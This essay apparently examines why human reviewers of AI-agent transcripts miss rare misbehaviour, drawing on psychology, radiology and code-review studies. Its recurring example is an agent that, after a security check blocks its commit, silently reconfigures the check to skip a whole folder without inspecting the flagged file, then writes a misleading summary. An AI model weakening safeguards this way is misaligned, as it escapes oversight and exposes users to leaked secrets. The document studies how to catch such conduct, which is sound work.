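It is unclear whether more experienced reviewers would miss less. Expertise could free attention by making the primary task easier, or it could train people to ignore whatever does not bear on that task. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 samples totaling 1,153 people, including nurses, basketball players, paramedics and police officers. On average, 62% of novices missed the unexpected event, compared with 56% of experts. The samples were small and their results varied, so the data are compatible with anything from a substantial advantage for experts to a slight disadvantage. Whether the event was relevant to the experts' field made no clear difference.

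Individual results vary widely. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when anesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of an operation in which the patient's head moved, 58% of the anesthesiologists missed the movement, compared with 17% of the students.

*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) reports another case in which experts did worse. The researchers asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. Half of the participants were shown a small gorilla near the edge of a print, and the two groups noticed it at similar rates. The others were shown a gorilla outlined in thickened ridges that spanned almost the whole print. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only 2 of 20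 analysts did. The analysts had spent about twice as long as the novices on the final pair, and they were much better at matching prints.

Robson and Tangen's explanation is that ridge thickness varies with the pressure of the finger, so analysts learn to ignore it. The result is somewhat fragile, because the difference is not statistically significant if only people who mentioned the gorilla unprompted count as having noticed it. But the explanation is easy to apply to software. Experienced engineers have seen thousands of one-line edits to settings files, nearly all of them routine. An engineer who has learned to skip such edits will review code faster and will usually be right to skip them, but may be more likely than a beginner to skip the invoice agent's edit.

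Choosing naturally observant reviewers doesn't look promising. *Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 samples, found little evidence that any of 14 measures of cognitive ability or 19 of personality predicts who will notice an unexpected object. Most of the samples were small, so the analysis could have missed modest effects. Simons and Jensen (2009), in *The effects of individual differences and task difficulty on inattentional blindness*, found that the demands of the task affect noticing, but a person's skill at the task does not predict it.

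The ability to notice unexpected events may not be a stable trait that reviewers can be selected for. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* reports that people who noticed the unexpected object in one task were hardly more likely than others to notice one in another task. A reviewer who caught a strange event last month may therefore have been lucky, or may have been doing a task that directed their attention toward it.

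In deliberate search, by contrast, Hults and colleagues cite research in which more conscientious airport baggage screeners missed fewer targets. Selecting and training reviewers may therefore be worthwhile when their job is to look for known kinds of misbehavior. For events that nobody has thought of, Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people with other goals or expectations, to whom the event might be relevant.

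### What people retain when they say they noticed nothing

All these miss rates depend on people's reports, and a person who says "no, nothing unusual" may be unsure, or may doubt that what they saw counts. Participants may also worry that admitting to seeing the gorilla will suggest they were neglecting the passes. Nartker and colleagues tested whether people who report noticing nothing have in fact seen something, in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, participants judged the arms of a cross while a red line appeared at the left or right edge of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and made them guess the side. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, as we would expect if about a quarter of them knew the side and the rest were guessing. Even people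 who were highly confident they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

In an experiment closer to the gorilla video, people who denied noticing the object retained much less information about it. An orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while they counted bounces. They could identify its color and shape slightly better than chance, roughly equivalent to 52% and 55% correct, but could not reliably say which side it had been on.

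Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had not been shown an extra shape whether they had noticed one. About 7% said they had, compared with 71% of those who had been shown the shape. Under the standard model of detection, these rates imply that people used a strict criterion, meaning they tended to say no when unsure. With a neutral criterion, the hit rate would have been about 84% and the false-alarm rate about 16%. So a little under half of the apparent blindness in this experiment could be reluctance to report.

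Nartker and colleagues take their results as evidence that inattention reduces awareness but doesn't eliminate it. Others read them more narrowly. A referee for the journal that published the study called the conclusion "modest but important" and tied it to the way researchers collect reports after the fact. For someone organising reviews, the philosophical dispute matters less than the reviewers' threshold for reporting. Some reviewers who report nothing may have partly noticed an odd step and decided it wasn't worth raising. A lower threshold might recover some of those cases, but with more false alarms.

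A more specific question might help too. "Did the agent change any security settings?" gives a reviewer more guidance than "Did anything look unusual?", and a reviewer who isn't sure can scroll back and check, which participants in these experiments couldn't do. But someone has to think of the right question, and anyone who already suspects the security settings could search the log for them directly.

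## Why plausible wrong text escapes careful readers

Most experiments on inattentional blindness use pictures or video, whereas transcripts are mostly text. A gorilla in a lung scan looks different from the lung around it, but a harmful command in a log has the same font and format as the harmless ones, so a reviewer has to read it to notice that anything is wrong. People also use what they have already read to interpret each new line, which makes it easy to accept a wrong line that fits the context.

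### A stray sentence in a radiology report

The experiment by Kates and colleagues shows how much it matters whether planted text fits the text around it. At teaching conferences, they gave 90 physicians four ordinary written radiology reports, with three minutes for each. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and suggest the next step in treatment.

One report contained an out-of-place sentence in a passage about the patient's bones. About half of the physicians received a version with a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." The rest received a version saying that the pupils were equal, round and reactive to light, which is a routine finding from an eye examination but can't be seen on any scan.

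Overall, 43 of the 90 physicians (47.8%) noticed the stray sentence. Of the 44 who received the television line, 33 (75.0%) noticed it, compared with only 10 of the 46 (21.7%) who received the eye finding. Senior physicians noticed the stray sentence more often than residents (61% versus 43%), but the gap could be due to chance in a group this small.

Kates and colleagues' methods section puts the television line in Format A, but their table puts it in Format B. The percentages are consistent only with the table, so the methods section probably contains an error that doesn't affect the result.

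A bigger problem is that the researchers never asked the physicians whether they had noticed anything odd. They counted those who underlined, circled or mentioned the inserted sentence. Someone asked to list abnormalities has little reason to write down that a patient's pupils are normal, so some physicians may have seen the eye finding and left it out. The experiment also had no formal full-attention condition, although colleagues in a pilot who knew to look for the inserted text found it easily, so it was at least legible. Because the physicians' task was to report abnormalities, the experiment did not meet Hults and colleagues' conditions for a strict test of inattentional blindness.

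Physicians who noticed the sentence rarely acted on it. Only one mentioned contacting the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. In a real report, a stray eye finding could mean that part of another patient's record had been included by mistake.

### The Moses illusion

Psychologists have studied plausible errors for decades with trick questions. The best known asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), they warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still answered 52.3% of the flawed ones as if nothing were wrong. People were more likely to accept a wrong name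 if it was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody accepted Nixon.

Other versions of the illusion work the same way. In Bohan (2007), *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, nearly 90% of people answered yes to "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", although a man with a widow is dead. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, shares little more than a surname and some fame with Neil Armstrong, the astronaut.

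*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) gives evidence against three simpler explanations. People find it easier to ignore such errors on instruction than to catch them, which would be strange if they were already noticing the errors and politely answering the question they thought was intended. They spend at least as long reading the wrong word when they miss the error as when they catch it, so they probably aren't skipping it. Studying the relevant facts just beforehand made people faster and more accurate at answering sound questions but no better at catching flawed ones, so failing to recall the right name doesn't seem to explain the illusion either.

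Kamas and colleagues conclude that readers compare a sentence with what they know only until the match is close enough. Moses, like Noah, is an old man from the Bible to whom God gave instructions, so he matches closely enough. Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* that people normally read this way, building only as much meaning as their task requires. Direct tests of this theory have had mixed results, but it fits the Moses illusion well, since readers can remember that the animals came in pairs without thinking about who built the ark.

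### A near match in a log

The invoice agent's edit closely resembles an acceptable one. Few reviewers would have objected if the agent had opened the file, found test data and told the security check to ignore that one file. Instead, it guessed that the file held test data and told the check to ignore the whole folder from now on. Both versions involve a blocked commit, a mention of test data, one new line in a settings file and a commit that goes through, so a reviewer who reads for the gist could easily mistake the agent's edit for the acceptable one.

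An anomaly that fits the topic, format and stated purpose of a log should therefore be harder to notice than one that looks out of place. If the agent had pasted song lyrics into the settings file, more reviewers would probably have stopped at step 37. This is an inference from radiology reports and trivia questions, and nobody seems to have tested it on agent transcripts. It would apply to transcripts if reviewers read them for the gist, as they presumably do when there are hundreds of steps.

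The error in the invoice run is in one respect harder to spot than the one in the trivia question. "Moses" is a wrong word, and a reader who stops to think about it will see that. In the invoice log, every line is accurate, including the closing summary, but the agent never opened the file. A reader can notice that only by asking what should have happened between the blocked commit and the edit, and a plausible explanation from the agent makes the reader less likely to ask.

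Nartker and colleagues found that people who deny noticing an unexpected shape can retain a trace of it. The evidence conflicts on whether the same is true of plausible errors in text. Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, tracked people's eyes as they read passages containing such errors and found that the errors disrupted reading only when people reported them. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* describes a similar result from recordings of brain activity, using questions such as where to bury the survivors of an air crash. But Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people were less confident when they fell for a flawed question than when they correctly answered a sound one. If reviewers' confidence drops in the same way, asking how sure they are about each step might bring out a few more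 doubts, though a single rating for the whole transcript would probably be too coarse.

### Attempts to make readers catch more

Warning people to expect errors does not help much. Speckmann and Unkelbach told 200 online participants that some of their 40 questions were impossible to answer, and offered "This question can't be answered in this form" as a choice every time. Participants still gave the expected wrong answer to 52.6% of the flawed questions. They rejected about 32% of the flawed questions and about 2% of the sound ones, so they could partly tell the two apart but needed a lot of evidence before objecting. Excluding questions about facts a participant didn't know hardly changed the result.

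In another of their experiments, students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They fell for about 40% of the flawed questions, compared with 48% among students who were paid nothing extra. Lack of motivation therefore explains only a small part of the illusion.

Extra time helped more. Beucler and colleagues had 100 people answer each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answer it again with no time limit. Participants rejected 20.4% of the flawed questions on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. Hurrying reviewers is a bad idea, but even with unlimited time, participants missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed questions.

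Expertise also helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, such as one about the state where the forty-niners went looking for oil (they were looking for gold). The students caught more errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

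Kamas and colleagues found a similar effect with capital letters. People missed 34% of errors in ordinary type and 25% when the wrong word was in capitals. Part of this modest gain arose because people were more willing to call any question with a capitalised word flawed, whether or not it was. A transcript viewer that highlights every change to a security setting would get reviewers to look at the right line, but they might still mistake it for something harmless.

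In another experiment, Kamas and colleagues asked some students only to say whether each question was flawed, without answering it. These students caught 62% of the flawed questions, compared with 40% for students who also had to give answers. They also wrongly rejected 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5%. Kamas and colleagues calculated that the two groups did not differ reliably in sensitivity, and that the students with one task were mostly just more willing to call a question flawed. With only about 26 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in sensitivity.

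Making text harder to read might also help reviewers catch errors, because text that reads easily may seem right for that reason alone. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that people caught more flawed questions when the font was difficult to read, but also answered fewer sound questions correctly. If easy reading does have this effect, agents' fluent, consistent writing would help their mistakes go unnoticed. But making logs unpleasant to read would be a poor solution. *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025) reports that harder-to-read text lowered readers' motivation and did not make them more attentive.

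Seeing one mistake does not make people more alert to others. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) put a typo in some questions or left out a word, and found that this second error seemed to distract people from the error of meaning. Logs are full of harmless failures, such as mistyped commands and tests that fail on the first try, which may distract reviewers in the same way.

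Readers who miss an error can also repeat it later. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked a false detail in a question were more likely to give that detail as an answer later. If this holds for transcripts, a reviewer who accepts the invoice agent's guess about test data may repeat it to colleagues as a fact.

### Errors planted in scientific manuscripts

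Peer review is closer to transcript review than short, low-stakes trivia questions are, because experts read long technical documents to find errors in them. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

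These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to leave errors out, and they found fewer. The most frequently reported error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding the error was presumably one reason for recommending rejection, so the comparison doesn't show that stricter reviewers read more carefully.

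Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors involving the study's context. These errors are hard to see in any single sentence because the reader has to compare it with something elsewhere. Likewise, the invoice agent's edit looks suspicious only when the reader compares it with the failed check and the unopened file.

The reviewers were in a randomised trial of training. Some attended a workshop, some received a self-taught package, and a control group got neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the package as focusing on what editors want, a rather general focus. According to a summary published by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after training. Six months later, the benefit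 was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers didn't spend more time on their reviews but were more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the short-lived gain may have come from being readier to criticise.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found 10 studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their methods. A short course on reviewing in general therefore seems unlikely to help transcript reviewers much. These trials don't rule out better results from training on a few specific patterns, such as an agent weakening a check that has just blocked it.

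### Eyes on the page, mind elsewhere

People who fall for the Moses illusion are paying attention to a single sentence, and they answer it sensibly. Over longer stretches of text, readers also stop following what they read, which psychologists call mind wandering. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (2025) puts it at 20% to 40% of reading time. Readers' eyes keep moving across the lines, and they may not realise that they have stopped taking in the text.

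Mind wandering alone could, in principle, cause many misses. If a reviewer's mind wanders 30% of the time, regardless of what is on the screen, there is a 30% chance that it will be wandering at step 37. *What breaks the flow of reading* (2022) notes that readers reread after almost half of such episodes, which would lower the chance of missing the step to somewhere above 15%. This estimate is rough, because the data come from people reading ordinary texts, and a reader whose mind wanders may still take in some of the page. *Demotivated, but still attentive* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between mind wandering and comprehension was only −0.21, meaning that people whose minds wander more tend to understand modestly less.

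It is unclear whether readers' minds would wander more or less with agent logs. *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading* (2026) reports that some experiments found more mind wandering with difficult texts and others found less. In one experiment, students' minds wandered more when they read easy texts on topics they cared less about. A long run of routine commands from somebody else's project might have the same effect.

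Mind wandering is easier to measure than inattentional blindness because researchers can test the same reader repeatedly. They interrupt readers at intervals to ask whether they were taking in the text, which catches more lapses than waiting for readers to notice their own. A company could do the same with its transcript reviewers to find out where in a log, or when in the working day, their attention tends to lapse, as long as the interruptions didn't reduce their attention overall.

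## Whether a separate anomaly pass finds more

An anomaly pass is a separate reading of a transcript, done only to look for things the agent should not have done. The invoice agent's reviewer would grade the rounding fix, then reread the transcript from the start. If they missed the settings edit because they were focused on the fix, the second reading should reveal it.

Adding a separate anomaly pass usually means a new instruction and more reading time, and often a different reader. Any of these could raise the hit rate. Rewording an instruction takes almost no time, while a second full reading can take much longer (the annotators in SHADE-Arena averaged 103 minutes per transcript). A clean test would have some reviewers reread with their old instruction and others with a new one, and would also test both instructions on first-time readers. The studies of radiologists and programmers each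 cover only part of that design.

### Narrow and broad instructions in radiology

In the lung-scan experiment, 50 radiologists had a narrow task, which was to mark every lung nodule at least 3 millimeters wide. Of these, 33 missed a large breast mass and 15 missed swollen lymph nodes. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up in which 30 other radiologists looked at the same scan and picked out its abnormalities from a list. Only 1 missed the mass, and 3 missed the swollen nodes.

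The share of radiologists who missed the mass fell from 66% to 3%, a drop far too large to be chance, but more than the instruction changed between the two groups. The original group had to click on individual nodules in seven scans, and the last scan had 11 nodules. The follow-up group saw two scans, on their own computers, and only had to say whether nodules were present. Their list of possible answers also named both a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Radiologists can easily see the mass when a list prompts them to check for it and they have little else to do, but we don't know how many would find it if they were simply told to report anything abnormal.

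The list may also have caused false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues don't mention among the scan's abnormalities. But nobody reported a breast mass or swollen nodes in the other scan, which was normal.

Hults and colleagues report a similar contrast in MRI scans from 60 patients with known brain lesions. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, missing about 8%. These were different readers, who may have been more skilled or taken more time, and they knew exactly what to look for. Since all 60 patients had lesions, the comparison also doesn't show how many false alarms the more specific instruction would cause.

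A third radiology study, also in Hults and colleagues' review, found no such benefit. Researchers told 18 radiologists that a set of abdominal scans came from liver donors and told 19 others that the scans came from kidney donors. Radiologists searched the named organ more thoroughly, but they were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. On average, they found only 1.76 of the 4 abnormalities. The groups were small, and the instruction may have had less effect because radiologists know that they should check the whole scan whatever the reason for it. Still, directing people to the right place evidently doesn't guarantee that they will report what is there.

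An eye-tracking study of clinicians who searched chest X-rays for nodules, described in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), suggests why. In about 30% of misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they glanced at it and moved on. In the remaining 45%, they looked at it for a long time or kept returning to it, so they had probably considered it and made the wrong decision.

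If transcript reviewers miss things in similar ways, a reviewer who skipped the settings edit might catch it just by rereading. One who read it and thought it was routine will probably think so again, unless the new instruction gives them a reason to reconsider.

Reviewers also can't reliably go back to only the parts they skipped. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people looked at a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on the 12 places where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A transcript viewer could record which steps the reviewer never opened, and so identify some of the gaps.

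### Telling code reviewers to look for security flaws

The best evidence that the instruction itself matters comes from code review, where researchers assigned instructions at random. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two security flaws. When a certain database error occurred, it wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

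One group received no special instruction. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. Two of these three also had a checklist.

| Instruction | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
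| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Developers with no instruction found 12% of the flaws and the other groups found 54%, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

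Everyone in this experiment was reading the code for the first time, so a second reading can't explain the difference. Developers who took longer were more likely to find the password problem, but the instruction still had a large effect after the researchers adjusted for time. Several developers who missed the problem without the instruction said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Only one person found it without the instruction, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

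The experiment didn't include a version of the code without flaws, so it can't show whether the instruction also increased false alarms. The researchers had also tried to remove every other problem from the code, which made the results easier to interpret, but we don't know whether developers looking for security flaws would have missed ordinary bugs more often. If so, changing the instruction for a single reading would help reviewers catch security flaws but make them miss more ordinary bugs, and they would need two readings to catch both. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 never finished it, and those who did may have been unusually willing to follow instructions.

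An earlier experiment comes closer to an anomaly pass because the same people read the code twice. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code allowed SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. For the other 66, it failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit. After the first review, the researchers said the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and asked anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

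In the first review, 52 of 80 developers found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 found the less familiar negative-number flaw. In the second reading, 13 of the 28 developers who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did (13%).

No group reread the code without the warning, so some of these 20 extra finds may be due to the additional time. But time alone probably doesn't explain most of them, because the code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 developers missed in the first review and nobody reported in the second. Some people may have seen the bug while looking for a security flaw and not thought it was worth mentioning.

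The warning also seems to have made some developers more willing to report a flaw. Among those who found the SQL injection in the second review, most explanations were that they had needed a reminder to think about security, but three developers said they had suspected the flaw in the first review and hadn't been confident enough to raise it. For those three, the warning lowered their criterion for reporting the flaw rather than improving their sensitivity to it.

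### What checklists add

In the 2022 experiment, adding a checklist to the security instruction did not measurably help reviewers find the two flaws, even though both checklists contained items that pointed to them. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For the MD5 flaw, the results are compatible with the tailored checklist doing anything from lowering the detection rate by 13 percentage points to raising it by 28.

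Some developers said the checklist made them return to a line they had passed over. Others read it only after finishing the review or ignored it. Several didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, so a reminder to check the method didn't help them. Braz and colleagues also review earlier studies of checklists in formal code inspections. In one, students who used checklists found more defects and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no significant difference.

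Radiologists often recommend checklists, but there is less evidence that they work. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review of errors in reading mammograms, recommends checklists and structured report templates to reduce inattention, but as advice rather than a tested result. Williams and colleagues also suggest checklists to help clinicians concentrate on one task at a time.

The list of answers in Williams and colleagues' follow-up was in effect a short checklist, and nearly everyone who used it found the breast mass. This is compatible with the code-review result because the studies made different comparisons. Williams and colleagues compared their list with an instruction to look for something else, while Braz and colleagues compared their checklists with an instruction to focus on security. Developers with checklists did far better than developers with no instruction. Radiologists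 also know what a breast mass looks like, whereas some of the developers didn't recognise MD5 as a problem.

For transcript review, this suggests that much of a checklist's value comes from telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for, and a sentence or two may do that just as well. Neither will help much if reviewers wouldn't recognise the problem when they saw it.

### Specific targets and broad categories

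An instruction can name something specific, such as a disabled test, or something broad, such as deception. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) studied people looking for both kinds of target at once. They call this task mixed hybrid search, "hybrid" because people search both a display and their memory of what counts as a target. Participants memorised three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. They then looked for any of the six in displays of up to 16 objects.

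The specific pictures stand for the disease a radiologist is mainly looking for. The categories stand for incidental findings, which are other problems the radiologist knows might be there and should report.

Participants missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the category targets. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, which is more like real radiology, participants missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the category targets. The gap disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

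Unlike people who miss a gorilla, these participants knew about every target and practised before the test. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the participants stopped searching too early. People find specific targets quickly, so they may get used to ending every search after about that long, before they have checked every object against the categories. Each experiment had only 12 participants, and none involved reading. If the result carries over to transcripts, a reviewer given a precise grading rubric and told to "also report any deception" would be most likely to miss the deception.

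Wolfe and colleagues propose reminders, such as showing people examples of the category targets before they start. They base this on the displays with two category targets, where participants found both 57% of the time. The expected rate was 42% if finding one had no effect on finding the other, so finding one may have reminded participants to look for more. The evidence is fairly weak because each participant saw only about 18 such displays, and participants who were briefly concentrating better would have been more likely to find both targets anyway.

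An experiment with 85 code reviewers gives some further support for reminders. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested how a colleague's comment about a bug affects reviewers. The comment reminded them of similar bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, but did not change how often they found other types.

A more thorough remedy, called divided effort, is to give each observer only one type of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) summarises experiments in which people searched X-ray images for two categories of object. People were less accurate when they searched for both at once than when they searched for each separately, especially if the categories had conflicting visual features. One explanation is that people hold a mental template of each target and the templates compete for attention. When targets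 were rare, giving different observers different target types led to significantly fewer misses than asking one observer to find everything.

For transcripts, one reviewer could grade the agent's work while another looked for weakened checks and a third compared the agent's summary with its actions. If what holds for X-ray images also holds for text, people may well do much worse when they check a rounding formula and look for weakened checks at the same time, because the two tasks have little in common. But dividing the work also adds reading time per transcript, which may explain some of the benefit.

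### After the first find

A reviewer who finds one problem may be less likely to find another. Radiologists discovered that finding one fracture made it harder to find a second in the same image. They called this effect "satisfaction of search" because they thought a satisfied reader stops looking. Wolfe and colleagues report that later research ruled out early stopping as the explanation, and some researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". Attention may instead lapse briefly after a find, or the reader may keep looking for more of what they just found.

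Hults and colleagues add that people's tendency to miss a second target is related to their scores on vigilance tests, so choosing reviewers carefully might reduce such misses.

It is unclear how much finding one bug affects a code reviewer's chance of finding another. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 developers reviewed a code change with bugs in two files, and they were more likely to find whichever bug came first. Finding the first bug may have made them less likely to notice the second, but they may also have become tired or impatient by the later file.

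In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers who found the ordinary bug were about as likely as others to find the security flaw. Finding the bug could still make a reviewer less likely to find the flaw, but skilled reviewers tend to find both, which could hide this effect. In eight of the explanations for missing the negative-number flaw, the developer had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

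The same could easily happen with the invoice run. Suppose the reviewer notices that the agent's new test covers payments but not refunds, a harmless gap that a colleague can fill later. The reviewer may take this for the anomaly they were looking for and stop reading. An anomaly pass should therefore require the reviewer to read to the end and note every problem, including harmless ones. This would address stopping early but not lapses of attention.

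### Two passes over the invoice run

On the first pass, the reviewer checks the arithmetic in the corrected function, reads the new test, confirms that the test suite passed and compares the result with the agent's summary. They find no problems in any of these. They see the settings edit, but it looks like a routine step between fixing a bug and opening a pull request. They mark the run as a success.

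Suppose the second pass asks the reviewer to find every point where a check, warning or permission rule stopped the agent, and to see what the agent did next. The reviewer soon comes to the blocked commit and the edit that followed. They search the log for the name of the blocked file and find that the agent never opened it. They then open the file to see whether the password is real. Whether or not it is, they can report that the agent, without asking anyone, set a security check to skip a whole folder from then on.

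This instruction works well because it makes the reviewer compare the edit with the event that prompted it, which someone reading for the gist would probably not do.

Other reasonable instructions would work less well. A reviewer told to look for deleted data, contact with outside servers and false statements could read all 58 steps, correctly report finding none, and miss the one-line settings edit. A reviewer told to "report anything unusual" would catch the edit only if they considered it unusual.

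The main limitation of an anomaly pass is that it helps most with problems that its instructions name and that the reviewer knows how to recognise. In the two-pass code experiment, after the warning, reviewers found a famous flaw in nearly half the cases where they had first missed it, and an unfamiliar flaw in about an eighth. They found none of the missed cases of an ordinary bug that the warning didn't mention.

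Open-ended instructions worked well for finding the dinosaur in Boger and colleagues' study but badly for finding the gorilla in the anesthesiologists' chest X-ray. They may work only for things that look strange at a glance, and much of an agent's misbehavior looks routine. A sensible compromise might be instructions that name a few general patterns, such as an agent working around something that blocked it, and end with an open question. Reviewers could add new patterns as they discover them, but the list would always be somewhat out of date.

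Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a severe anomaly and the first pass catches 4. If a separate anomaly pass caught 13% to 46% of the other 16, as in the two-pass code experiment, it would find 2 to 7 more. That would take about 1,000 extra readings, or roughly 140 to 500 for each additional anomaly. If reviewers wrongly reported 5% of the 980 harmless transcripts, they would also raise 49 false alarms.

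Even this may be too optimistic, because the developers who reread the code had just learned that it contained a vulnerability. A reviewer doing an anomaly pass on ordinary transcripts knows that about 98 in 100 contain nothing severe.

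## Why rare misbehavior is missed even by people looking for it

People searching for something miss a larger share of cases when it is rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who knows that only 2 in 100 transcripts contain severe misbehavior will probably miss a larger share of it than one who expects it in half of them. Unlike people with inattentional blindness, these searchers know what they are looking for, so an anomaly pass doesn't remove the problem.

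### Baggage, mammograms and a phone game

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made the effect well known with experiments in 2007, in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays of bags. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did, according to the summary in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering prevalence alone can raise the miss rate in such experiments from 10% to 30–40% or more.

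People do even worse with extremely rare items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about inspecting luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this gap may come from lack of practice, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. But the gap suggests that the frequency of each type of target matters, as well as the overall frequency of targets. Even if 2% of transcripts contain severe misbehavior, any one type, such as an agent switching off a password check, could be far rarer.

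The best evidence from professionals comes from a hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period did. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

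The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. That reasonably addresses the worry about motivation, but interruptions and workload could still have contributed.

Airport security officers also seem to miss more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which officers checked five sets of X-rayed bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where officers were better at spotting them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, which is one argument for planting test cases among real ones.

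### When people decide and when they give up

The leading explanation comes from Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. They propose that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need before calling an item a target (the decision criterion) and how long they search before concluding that there is nothing to find (the quitting threshold). When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

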